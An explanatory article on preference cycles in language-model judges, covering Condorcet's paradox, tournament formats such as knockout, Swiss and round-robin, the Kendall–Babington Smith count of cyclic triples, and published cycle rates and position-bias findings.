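# Intransitive preferences in AI judges and how tournament format decides which output wins

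## What is a preference cycle, and why does it matter when an AI model is the judge?

A preference cycle is a set of preferences that runs in a circle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Philosophers, economists and voting theorists have long studied such cycles in people and electorates. They now matter in artificial intelligence because developers use language models, the systems behind chatbots, to compare the outputs of other language models two at a time. The verdicts may not fit any ranking. If they form a cycle, every possible ranking contradicts at least one of them, and the winner can depend on which pairs the model compared and how the developer combined the results.

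### Judges and verdicts

A judge is a language model that compares candidates. A candidate may be a single answer to a prompt or a whole model being ranked on a leaderboard. Saying that a judge "prefers" A to B means only that it names A as the better one when given both.

The practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), a name that comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). They wanted to evaluate chatbots on open-ended questions, which have no answer key and for which human evaluation is slow and expensive. GPT-4, then a leading model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

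The judge can score each answer separately, or it can read two answers and say which is better. Scoring seems more convenient, since ten answers need only ten scores, and those scores always put the answers in order, apart from ties. Comparing every pair of the same ten answers takes 45 verdicts, and these can form a cycle in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) explains the reason for pairwise comparison with the example of an optometrist, who shows patients two lenses and asks which is better instead of asking what their prescription should be. A comparison draws attention to the place where two options differ, and a judge may notice an error there that it would have missed if it had seen each answer alone.

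Another, more mundane reason is that scores are coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about 20 different values. On 7,000 pairs of answers, the separate scores tied 59.8% of the time, against 3.9% for direct comparisons. Choosing by score achieved 21.1% of the possible improvement from picking at random to always picking the better answer, while choosing by direct comparison achieved 61.2%. The pairs included 500 easy ones that inflate these figures, and the advantage of comparisons did not always hold up in stricter tests with four answers per prompt.

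Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) present evidence against direct comparison in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They took the answer that a judge had liked less, rewrote it to be wordier or to sound more assertive or flattering, and asked the judge again. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, while preferences inferred from separate scores flipped in 9%. In another test, both answers were designed to follow the instructions equally well, so a tie was the right verdict. Depending on the judge, separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases and direct comparisons in 2% to 7%. Judges that compare answers directly almost always pick a side, which helped in Landesberg's experiment and is useful when one answer really is better, but is harmful when the answers differ only in tone.

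Developers have mostly accepted that bargain, and they use pairwise verdicts for three main jobs.

- **Ranking models.** Under Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the rulebook of a company that tests AI models, judges compare two models' work on the same office task for depth of analysis and for presentation. The company converts the results into Elo ratings, a scale of playing strength that comes from chess.
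- **Choosing one output among n.** In best-of-n selection a model writes several answers to one prompt and the user gets the one that the judge selects. Guan and Du did this with eight solutions per problem. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 reached 39.8% accuracy with their method and 26.9% when they simply took its most common answer.
- **Ranking ideas or documents.** *SABER-Math* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical search, uses a judge to compare 150 candidate documents. In Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, had hypotheses compete in an Elo tournament, where each starts at 1200 points and similar, newer and top-ranked ones get priority for matches.

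### Transitivity

Preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C always means preferring A to C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives an example of what can go wrong when they aren't. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and she will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She brings A to a dealer, who offers to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging ten cents each time. She accepts every offer and ends up with A again, thirty cents poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump, and Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, presents such pumps as a way to show that cyclic preferences are irrational.

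Cyclic preferences are a problem for an AI judge mainly because they cannot guide a choice among the three answers, a point made in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Whichever answer a developer returns to the user, the judge preferred one of the other two. The judge does not lose money through its cycles, since nobody charges it for swaps.

Three candidates make three pairs, so a judge that never declares a tie can produce eight possible sets of verdicts. Six are rankings, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. Larger cycles are possible, but if the judge has compared every pair, a larger cycle always includes three candidates that form a cycle of their own, called a cyclic triple. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Checking for cyclic triples is therefore enough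 to tell whether a complete set of verdicts without ties is a ranking.

### Condorcet's paradox

It is tempting to think of a cycle as a mistake by the judge. Sometimes it is. But the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician of the eighteenth century, showed that majority votes can run in a circle even when every voter is perfectly consistent. Criteria can take the place of voters. Suppose a judge ranks three answers separately on accuracy, clarity and brevity:

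| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

If the majority of criteria decides each pair, A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. Each result is two to one, and together they form a cycle, although each row of the table is a proper ranking. Reading the answers more carefully would not help, because the cycle comes from the vote and every row may already be correct.

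In Guan and Du's method, five verifiers vote on every match. Each verifier is a language model instructed to look at one aspect of a solution, such as its logical soundness. Guan and Du report that the individual verifiers are transitive in 89% to 98% of triples, but because of Condorcet's paradox, the vote that decides each match need not be as transitive.

### Three things that can be cyclic

The claim that "the judge is intransitive" is ambiguous because it could be about one judge's verdicts on one prompt, the pooled verdicts of several judges or criteria, or the average win rates between models over many prompts. Evidence about one of these is not enough to establish whether the others are intransitive.

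When one judge compares three answers to the same prompt, two at a time, its verdicts form a cycle if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is the kind of cycle that matters when a single judge picks the best of n answers.

Pooling verdicts from several judges can create a cycle even when no single judge has one, and even without a vote. Artificial Analysis, for example, draws one judge from a panel of three to decide each pairwise comparison. Suppose three such judges have the rankings shown in the rows of the table above. If the draw assigns A against B to the first judge, B against C to the second, and C against A to the third, the recorded verdicts form a cycle.

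Leaderboards usually report average win rates, which can show a cycle even when no single prompt has one. The rows of the table can also be read as three prompts on which a judge ranks the outputs of models A, B and C. A beats B on two of the three prompts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. The average win rates therefore form a cycle, at 67% each, though the judge's ranking on each prompt is consistent. Averaging can also hide cycles. If the verdicts on one prompt form a cycle in one direction and those on another prompt form a cycle in the other, every average is 50% and neither cycle shows.

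In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found cycles on single prompts with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, but none in the average win rates among 20 models when the judge saw each pair in both orders. They suggest that the many transitive verdicts outweigh the few cyclic ones in the averages.

### Who meets whom

The format is the plan of who meets whom. Four formats matter here.

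In a fixed-baseline format, the judge compares each candidate with one reference candidate, which takes n − 1 comparisons if the reference is one of the n candidates. The benchmark AlpacaEval uses this format, with GPT-4-Turbo as the reference model. A knockout eliminates the loser of each comparison, so it also takes n − 1 comparisons to leave one winner.

The Swiss system runs for a set number of rounds, pairs candidates with similar records and eliminates none. Each round has n/2 comparisons and there are usually about log₂ n rounds, so the total is about (n/2) log₂ n comparisons. *SABER-Math* uses a typical pairing method, in which the first round is random and each later round matches documents that have a close number of wins and have not met before. A round-robin compares every candidate with every other, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons.

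| Format | Comparisons | 8 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | n − 1 | 7 | 63 |
| Knockout | n − 1 | 7 | 63 |
| Swiss system | about (n/2) log₂ n | 12 | 192 |
| Round-robin | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | 2,016 |

Each comparison in these counts may need many calls to a model. Judges tend to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt (position bias), so careful users ask twice and swap the order. Guan and Du's method uses five verifiers and both orders, so each match takes ten calls. Their knockout of eight solutions needs 70 calls, and a round-robin would need 280. Leaderboards multiply the count again by the number of prompts. In *WATERFALL* (2026), a project that uses a judge to choose among designs for training rewards, a Swiss tournament cost $8.48 and a round-robin cost $15.40.

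A round-robin of eight candidates compares all 28 pairs, while a knockout compares seven and skips 21. If the judge's preferences are transitive, skipping them does no harm, because the best candidate beats every other and so wins either format, whatever the draw. If the preferences aren't transitive, the knockout winner might have lost to a candidate it never faced.

A fixed baseline has the same weakness. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. With B as the baseline, A finishes above it and C below, so the order is A, B, C. With C as the baseline, the order is B, C, A. Changing the baseline moves A from first to last, even though the judge's verdicts stay the same.

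### How the results add up

The format determines only which comparisons the judge makes. An aggregation rule then turns the verdicts into a winner or a ranking. The two are easy to confuse because descriptions of tournaments mention them together. Elo is an aggregation rule that converts wins and losses into ratings, however the matches were chosen. A knockout is a format that includes its own aggregation rule, which is that the last candidate remaining wins.

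*FaST* (2025), a paper on tailoring language models to individual users, separates judging from rating. A judge first decided all 105 pairings of 15 methods in a round-robin. The researchers then calculated ratings from those results. Every method started at 1500 points, each result changed the ratings, and the researchers averaged the final ratings over 25 random orderings of the same matches. They could have applied a different rating rule to the same verdicts, such as counting how many opponents each method beat.

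Formats and rules can also be paired in other ways. Xu and colleagues combine a round-robin with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that gives each candidate a single strength score and derives all win probabilities from the differences between scores. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) combines Swiss pairing with Elo. An experiment that compares "Elo" with "knockout" may therefore change both which pairs are compared and how the winner is calculated. When there is a cycle, reasonable rules can produce different winners even from a full round-robin, where every pair has a verdict.

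## How often do AI judges produce cycles, and how are they counted?

Published figures for how often AI judges contradict themselves range from under 1% to 68%. Some judges are more consistent than others, but much of that range comes from differences in how researchers count contradictions. Some count triples of candidates, while others count prompts, answers or whole sets of answers. They also treat ties and repeated questions differently.

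### Counting cyclic triples

The usual way to count cycles dates from 1940, when the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed it as a test of whether someone who compares things two at a time is a reliable judge. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to language models that rank people by how urgently they need housing or medical care.

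Suppose a judge has compared every pair of n candidates once, without ties, and let sᵢ be the number of candidates that candidate i beat. The number of cyclic triples is

T = C(n,3) − Σ C(sᵢ,2)

where C(n,3) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 is the number of triples, C(s,2) = s(s − 1)/2 is the number of pairs among s candidates, and Σ means the sum over all n candidates.

The formula can count cycles from win totals alone because every transitive triple has exactly one candidate that beats both of the others, while a cyclic triple has none. A candidate with s wins beats both others in C(s,2) triples, one for each pair of candidates it has beaten. Adding these counts across all candidates counts each transitive triple once, and the remaining triples are cyclic.

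For example, suppose A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. The win totals are 2, 2, 1 and 1, so the sum is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2. Subtracting this from the four possible triples leaves two cyclic ones, (A, B, D) and (A, C, D).

Cycles are most numerous when the candidates all have about the same number of wins. The maximum, Tmax, is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency, written ζ (zeta), compares the count with this maximum:

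ζ = 1 − T/Tmax

It is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. It is 0 in the example above, which has two cyclic triples, the most that four candidates can have.

| Candidates | Triples | Most cycles possible | Cycles expected from coin-flipping | Average ζ from coin-flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 56 | 20 | 14 | 0.30 |
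| 30 | 4,060 | 1,120 | 1,015 | 0.09 |

The coefficient is hard to compare across sets of different sizes. A judge that picks each winner by coin flip averages 0.30 with eight candidates but only 0.03 with 100, so a score of 0.30 with 100 candidates would indicate some real order in the judge's preferences.

The cycle rate, T divided by C(n,3), does not have this problem, because coin-flipping gives 25% for any number of candidates. Pokharel and colleagues print the denominator as C(n,2), the number of pairs. That must be a misprint, since they define the rate as a share of triples and the rest of their algebra only works with C(n,3).

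### What random errors would produce

Occasional slips are enough to produce cycles. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and a judge gets each pair right with probability p, independently of the other pairs. Its verdicts can form a cycle in two ways:

- It is right that A beats B and that B beats C, but wrong about A and C. The probability is p²(1 − p).
- It is wrong about A and B and about B and C, but right that A beats C. The probability is p(1 − p)².

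The two add up to p(1 − p), which is therefore the expected cycle rate for any number of candidates. A judge that errs on 5% of pairs has an expected cycle rate of 4.75%. The rate rises to 9% for a judge that errs on 10% of pairs, 16% for one that errs on 20%, and 25% for one that flips a coin.

A judge can have a low cycle rate and still be inaccurate. The formula gives the same result for p and 1 − p, so a judge that is wrong about every pair produces no cycles and ranks the outputs in exactly the reverse of the correct order.

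Real judges also make more mistakes when two candidates are close, and those mistakes cause fewer cycles. If a judge's only mistake among eight candidates is to swap two neighbours, its verdicts still form a ranking with no cycles. If its only mistake is to prefer the eighth candidate to the first, that verdict creates six cyclic triples, one with each candidate in between.

Pokharel and colleagues calculate how the cycle rate changes with the number of candidates, n, in a version of the Bradley-Terry model where candidates are equally spaced in strength. Errors between distant candidates are very rare in this model, so nearly all cycles involve close neighbours. The expected number of cycles grows in proportion to n and the number of triples in proportion to n³, so the cycle rate falls roughly as 1/n².

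They then report that the cycle rates of real judges stay about the same as the number of candidates grows, and conclude that the judges' errors do not follow the model's pattern. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because they varied the number of candidates by drawing random subsets from one fixed group of people. A random subset has on average the same cycle rate as the whole group, whatever causes the errors. In the model, by contrast, adding candidates stretches the scale, which moves the first and last candidates further apart.

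The same fact means that a small sample is enough to estimate the cycle rate. Comparing every pair among 30 people takes 435 comparisons, while the largest group in the study, 698 families, would take 243,253. A judge can also skip pairs at random. If it compares 40% of them, about 6% of triples have all three verdicts. With 325 candidates, that is still hundreds of thousands of triples.

### The published counts

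Researchers have counted cycles on several kinds of task. Xu and colleagues used answers to the everyday instructions in AlpacaEval, as did *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) had judges compare summaries of the same article, and *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) used long answers to questions that need an explanation. Guan and Du measured how consistent their verifiers were on solutions to problems in mathematics, chess and other subjects. *Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) looked for cycles after pooling a judge's results over several questions.

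| Study | Judge | Candidates | Order and ties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 3 answers | Both orders, averaged | 4.0–8.5% of prompts cyclic |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3 answers | Both orders, averaged | 20.9–22.9% of prompts cyclic |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four judges | 8 summaries | Three calls per pair, no ties | 0.8–4.1% of triples cyclic |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 3 answers | Majority of three calls | 4.7% cyclic |
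| Jahan and colleagues | Llama-4-Scout | 3 answers | Majority of three calls | 12.2% cyclic |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3 answers | Majority of three calls | 15.3% cyclic |
| Pokharel and colleagues | Three small open models | 325–698 people | One random order, ties allowed | About 2–5% of triples cyclic (converted from ζ) |
| Guan and Du | GPT-5-mini | 8 solutions | Both orders, conflicts settled at random, "no preference" allowed | 4.3–10.8% of triples not transitive |
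| Guan and Du | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8 solutions | Same | 2.5–6.8% of triples not transitive |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | 7 answers | Both orders, conflicts count as ties | 68% of answers in a non-transitive group |
| Liu and colleagues | Ten judges | 7 systems | Derived from separate scores | 34.7% of five-question pools contain a cycle |

GPT-3.5-Turbo, the oldest judge in the table, has the highest cycle rates among individual triples, at 21% to 23%. This is close to the rate for coin-flipping, and a judge that erred at random on about a third of all pairs would produce the same result. GPT-4-Turbo produced far fewer cycles on the same prompts. Its rate was lowest when the three models differed clearly in quality and highest when all three were similar.

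The newest judges in the table, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, date from 2025, and the rates may be different for later models. Both judges were least consistent when Guan and Du asked them to judge how well a solution handled edge cases.

A cycle count also ignores the strength of preferences. If a judge is certain that A beats B and that B beats C, the triple counts as a cycle whether the judge gives A a 49% chance of beating C or a 0% chance. Xu and colleagues therefore add a softer measure. For each pair in a triple, they use the Bradley-Terry model to predict the win probability from those of the other two pairs, then measure how far the prediction is from the judge's actual preference. If A beats C with probability 80% and B beats C with probability 60%, the model predicts that A beats B with probability 73%. If the judge is undecided between A and B, there is no cycle, but its preferences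 don't fit a single scale of strength.

On this measure, where 0 means a perfect fit, GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.11 to 0.14 and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored about 0.26. The measure also gave different scores for two sets of models on which GPT-4-Turbo had the same cycle rate, 3.98%.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

Gemini-2.5-Flash appears twice in the table, with 15.3% in one study and 2.5% to 6.8% in another. The studies used different tasks, but much of the gap may come from how they calculated these percentages.

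For a triple A, B and C, Jahan and colleagues look first at the verdicts on A and B and on B and C. If A beats B and B beats C, the verdict on A and C settles whether the triple is cyclic. If B beats both A and C, the triple is transitive whatever the verdict on A and C, so they call it "not testable".

If the researchers left such triples out of the denominator, their percentages are higher than ordinary cycle rates. All cyclic triples are testable, but a transitive triple is testable only if B is in the middle of the ranking, which happens a third of the time if the labels are random. A judge that flipped coins would then have a cycle rate of 50% instead of 25%. On that assumption, the reported 4.7%, 12.2% and 15.3% correspond to about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples, and the result for Gemini-2.5-Flash falls within the range that Guan and Du found.

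In this study, the judges' consistency was also a poor guide to their accuracy. GPT-4o agreed with human preferences 69% of the time and the other two judges 68%, although the three judges' cycle rates differed by a factor of three. A judge that erred independently on 31% of pairs would have a cycle rate of 21%, well above that of any of the three. This suggests that much of their disagreement with people is systematic. For example, a judge that always favours longer answers may often disagree with people without producing cycles.

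If a judge can declare a tie, the three comparisons among A, B and C have 27 possible sets of verdicts instead of eight. Thirteen of these fit a ranking in which candidates may share a place. Two of the other 14 are cycles, and the remaining 12 are milder contradictions, such as calling A equal to B and B equal to C while preferring A to C. A count of triples that are "not transitive" may include all 14, so it can be much higher than a count of cycles.

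The order in which a judge reads two answers can affect how often its verdicts form cycles. If a judge always picks the answer it reads first, and the researcher always shows A before B, B before C, and A before C, the verdicts consistently rank the answers A, B, C. If the researcher instead randomizes the order for each pair, the same judge's verdicts are effectively random and form a cycle 25% of the time. Asking in both orders exposes the problem, but the researcher still has to decide what to do when the two verdicts conflict. Guan and Du choose between conflicting verdicts at random, which can create cycles.

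Having the judge compare each pair several times and taking the majority verdict removes some random errors before cycles are counted. If a judge errs independently on 20% of calls, its expected cycle rate is 16% with one call per pair and 9% with the majority of three. The benefit is smaller if the judge tends to repeat its mistakes, as it may when its settings allow little randomness.

A judge's verdict can be unclear. Pokharel and colleagues found that their judges sometimes named one person as the more urgent case and then argued for the other, so they had a second language model read the whole response and decide which person the judge had chosen.

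### Counts in other units

The highest figure in the table, 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, is the share of answers that belong to a group in which each answer can be reached from every other through a chain of preferences (a strongly connected component, in graph theory). Yu and colleagues report this share instead of a cycle rate, and it can be much higher because a single verdict can put every answer in one group. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers consistently, except that it prefers the last to the first. Five of the 35 triples are cyclic, a cycle rate of 14%, but all seven answers are in the group, so the share is 100%.

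Ties enlarge these groups further. Yu and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders, and if the verdicts conflict, they record a tie, which counts as a link in both directions. A judge that ties neighbouring answers in a ranking of seven but is right about every other pair has no cycles among its clear verdicts. The links between neighbours still put all seven answers in one group, so this judge also scores 100%. The 68% is therefore compatible with a fairly low cycle rate. The share ranged from 64% to 75% across the five sets of instructions that make up the average.

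*TrustJudge*, a 2026 paper by Wang, Song and colleagues, instead measures how often subsets of k candidates contain a transitivity violation, according to Pokharel and colleagues. The result depends on k. Without ties, four candidates can have zero, one or two cyclic triples, so if 5% of triples are cyclic, between 10% and 20% of sets of four contain a cycle. Larger sets are even more likely to contain one.

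Liu and colleagues counted cycles with a different origin, which arise when votes are combined across questions. They took quality scores that ten judges had given to answers from 63 AI systems on the Arena-Hard benchmark, and sorted the systems into nine groups of seven with similar ability. For each judge and group, they pooled five questions at a time and counted each question as a vote for whichever system in a pair had the higher-scoring answer. Of the 3,600 resulting sets of votes, 1,249 contained a cycle.

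The judges had scored each answer separately, so no single question produced a cycle. All the cycles came from pooling results across questions, as in Condorcet's paradox.

The 25% benchmark does not apply to pooled rankings like these. If three voters rank three candidates at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations (5.6%) produce a majority cycle. A set of seven systems has 35 triples, however, and one cyclic triple is enough to put the set among the 34.7%, so the share of cyclic triples could be as low as 1%.

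The share of sets with a cycle ranged from 22% in the group of weakest systems to 41% in the group ranked 43rd to 49th. With only five questions and seven similar systems, many of the votes must have been close. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found no cycles in averages taken over a whole benchmark, using models of more varied ability.

### Low averages and many affected documents

Gupta and Kumar show that cycles can look rare when counted by triple but common when counted by article. They took 30 articles, each with eight machine-written summaries, and asked four judges which of two summaries was better on a given criterion. Eight summaries make 56 triples, which gives 1,680 triples per judge for each criterion. On coherence, the average cycle rate was between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples, but between a third and a half of the articles had at least one cycle. On other criteria, up to two thirds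 of the articles did.

This is partly because each article has 56 triples, any of which could be cyclic. If each triple had an independent 0.8% chance of being cyclic, 36% of articles would have at least one cycle. The last column of this table applies the same calculation to each judge's average rate of cyclic triples for coherence.

| Judge | Cycle rate | Cyclic triples (approximate) | Articles with a cycle | Most cycles in one article | Articles expected if cycles were spread at random |
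|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 13 | 10 of 30 | 2 | 11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 24 | 14 of 30 | 4 | 16 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 37 | 15 of 30 | 8 | 21 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% | 69 | 15 of 30 | 17 | 27 |

Gupta and Kumar argue that the low averages hide a concentration of inconsistency in a few documents. But Llama-3.1-70B's roughly 13 cycles are spread over ten articles, with no more than two in any article, and even two cycles can come from a single inconsistent verdict.

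The argument holds for Mistral-Small-3.1. Its cycles affect only 15 articles, compared with about 27 if they were spread at random, and one article accounts for a quarter of the cycles. On that article, 17 of the 56 triples (30.4%) are cyclic. The maximum is 20, and coin flips would give 14 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. Mistral's verdicts on that article's eight summaries were therefore no more consistent than coin flips, although its average across articles, 4.1% of triples, is what a judge with an error rate of only 4% would have.

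One judge can also have a higher average cycle rate than another but produce cycles in fewer articles. On fluency, Llama-3.1-70B had a cycle rate of 3.3% and at least one cycle in two thirds of the articles. Mistral's rate on coherence was higher, but only half of the articles had a cycle.

The share of prompts with at least one cycle depends heavily on the number of candidates. Three candidates form only one triple, so this share equals the cycle rate, which is why Xu and colleagues can report a percentage of prompts. With 100 candidates there are 161,700 triples, and almost any judge would produce at least one cycle on almost every prompt.

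Neither number shows where in the ranking the cycles are. If a judge clearly prefers one of eight answers to all the others, a cycle among the three worst doesn't affect which answer a developer should return to the user. A cycle among the three best leaves no clear winner, but it adds the same amount to the cycle rate.

### Consistency within a run and stability between runs

The counts so far come from a single set of verdicts. A developer may also want to know whether the judge would produce the same ranking if it repeated all the comparisons. Pokharel and colleagues point out that a judge can produce few cycles but change its ranking when it repeats the comparisons, or the reverse.

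A judge that picked a random ranking each morning and applied it all day would never contradict itself within a run, but its rankings would be unrelated from one day to the next. If a judge instead gave the same cyclic verdicts every time, it would contradict itself in every run, yet any fixed method of turning those verdicts into a ranking would always give the same result.

Pokharel and colleagues tested three small open models, which they call Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, on records of people who sought housing help in St. Louis and of emergency department patients. Each judge compared a random 40% of the pairs in each group, and the researchers turned the verdicts into a ranking. They then repeated the process with a new random sample.

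They measured consistency within a run with ζ, and agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ (tau), which is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.9 means the rankings agree on 95% of pairs.

| Group | Llama: ζ | Llama: τ | DeepSeek: ζ | DeepSeek: τ | Qwen: ζ | Qwen: τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 698 families | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.815 | 0.885 | 0.793 | 0.930 |
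| 561 young people | 0.917 | 0.923 | 0.851 | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.925 |
| 500 emergency patients | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.896 | 0.819 | 0.897 |

Llama had the highest ζ in every group, including a fourth group of 325 single adults, and Qwen had the highest τ in every group. Qwen's lead among young people and emergency patients is not meaningful, because it is less than 0.002, or fewer than one pair in a thousand, and each τ comes from only two runs. Its lead among families is more convincing. Qwen was the least consistent judge in that group, but its two rankings agreed on about 96% of pairs, compared with 94% for Llama's.

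Because each run used a different sample of pairs, τ depends on the number of comparisons as well as on the judge. In Pokharel and colleagues' simulations of judges with ζ = 0.5, τ between two runs was about 0.55 with 20 candidates and about 0.79 with 100. Each candidate in the larger group was compared 99 times instead of 19, so individual errors had less effect on its rank.

The researchers recommend comparing every pair in a small sample before ranking a whole group. If ζ is high but the rankings are unstable, the judge needs to make more comparisons. If ζ is low, they write, "no amount of additional data" will solve the problem. That is right when the judge repeats the same contradictions every time, but too pessimistic when its errors are random. Their own simulations produced fairly stable rankings at a ζ of 0.5, and taking the majority of repeated calls would reduce random errors and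 raise ζ. Asking about the same pairs again would help to distinguish random errors from repeated contradictions.

Neither test can detect a judge that is biased in a consistent way. But consistency still matters to a family waiting for housing, because if the judge's verdicts form a cycle, the family's place in the queue depends partly on how the ranking method breaks the cycle.

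## What causes the cycles, and can they be reduced?

A judge may contradict itself because it makes random mistakes, because the order of the answers sways it, because the answers are almost equally good, or because it applies different criteria to different pairs. Repeating each comparison and taking the majority verdict helps against random mistakes, but a judge that switches criteria will give the same cyclic verdicts every time.

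### What each explanation predicts

Researchers can partly distinguish these explanations by repeating a comparison, swapping the order of the two answers, and comparing answers that differ more in quality.

| Explanation | Same question asked again | Order swapped | Wider quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Verdict sometimes changes | Changes no more often than when asked again | Fewer cycles, if errors are rarer on easy pairs |
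| Position bias | Verdict repeats | Verdict moves to the other answer | Fewer cycles |
| Near-equal candidates | Verdict may change | Verdict may change | Fewer cycles |
| Shifting criteria | Verdict repeats, and so does the cycle | Verdict stays the same | Fewer cycles, if one criterion comes to decide every pair |

Near-equality is mainly a condition that lets the other causes take effect. All four explanations in the table imply fewer cycles as the quality gap grows, so finding that pattern does little to identify the cause. Repeating comparisons and swapping the order of the outputs are better tests.

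A simple model shows how position bias can cause cycles. Suppose a judge picks the answer it reads first unless the other one is better by at least 1.5 points, and the true qualities of A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1. The judge always prefers A to C, but its verdicts on A and B and on B and C depend on the order. If it judges each pair once, with the two answers in random order, its verdicts form a cycle a quarter of the time.

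Asking this judge about each pair in both orders and treating conflicting verdicts as ties removes the cycle, but it leaves a different contradiction, in which A ties with B and B ties with C, yet A beats C. The judge gives the same verdict in both orders only when one output is really better, and it is impossible for A to be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Position bias of this kind therefore cannot explain a cycle that remains after both orders are checked.

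### Position bias and close pairs

Recent judges behave much like this model. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small models from the GPT-5.4, Ministral and Gemma families compare school texts for ease of reading and student essays for quality. They used human ratings to measure the gap between the two texts in each pair. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict whichever text came first on 96% of the reading pairs with the widest gaps, but on only 66% of those with the narrowest. When its verdicts conflicted, it almost always picked the first text.

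None of the six judges produced full cycles when only verdicts that stayed the same after swapping the order of the outputs were counted. Between 3.6% and 29.3% of triples, depending on the judge and the texts, were contradictory because they had two ties and one clear preference. Judges that changed their verdicts more often when the order changed also had more of these contradictions (correlation 0.93). The smallest nonzero share for any type of contradiction was 0.4%, which suggests that the researchers checked only a few hundred triples per judge and could have missed rare cycles.

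*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also shows that judges are less consistent when answers are close in quality. Judges compared six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability, and in the hard version all six came from Gemini-2.5-Flash. When the two answers in a pair were shown in both orders, Gemini-2.5-Pro's verdicts conflicted on 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones. For GPT-5-Chat, the figures were 14% and 44%. The hard version more closely resembles best-of-n selection, in which one model writes all the answers.

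Feng and colleagues ran two Qwen judges ten times each and found that the overall rate of conflicting verdicts hardly varied. If each run had produced conflicts at random among the 9,750 pairs, the rate would also have been fairly stable, but its variance would have been two to eleven times larger, depending on the judge and the version of the test. Assuming that the runs covered all the questions, many of the same pairs must have caused conflicts each time, as position bias predicts.

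### What remains after swapping

Xu and colleagues tested the causes more directly, using 20 models' answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, they checked every set of three models and found that contradictions were most common when the models had similar win rates. They also added up how much the judge's preference changed with the order of the answers across the three pairs in each set. Contradictions were more common when this total was larger.

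Their figures include contradictions that involve ties. They average the judge's preference over both orders and count anything between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. Without that rule, GPT-4-Turbo's rates fall from 4.0–8.5% to 0.25–2.9%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 21–23% to 0.25–2.0%. Comparing GPT-3.5-Turbo's higher rates with the 25% rate of a judge that flips coins is therefore misleading, because most of its contradictions involved near-ties.

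To separate position bias from other causes, Xu and colleagues looked at prompts on which all three verdicts stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. For three models of similar ability, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed a cycle on one of 217 such prompts. On the other 588 prompts, where swapping changed at least one verdict, they counted 67 contradictions, including those with ties. They conclude that position bias is only one cause, and that the judge's own criteria can be cyclic when answers are close, as in rock-paper-scissors.

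One cycle in 217 is weak evidence for that conclusion, because random error could easily produce it. Swapping the order doesn't catch a wrong verdict if the judge makes the same mistake in both orders. If the judge erred independently 6% of the time in each order, 217 prompts would produce about one cycle.

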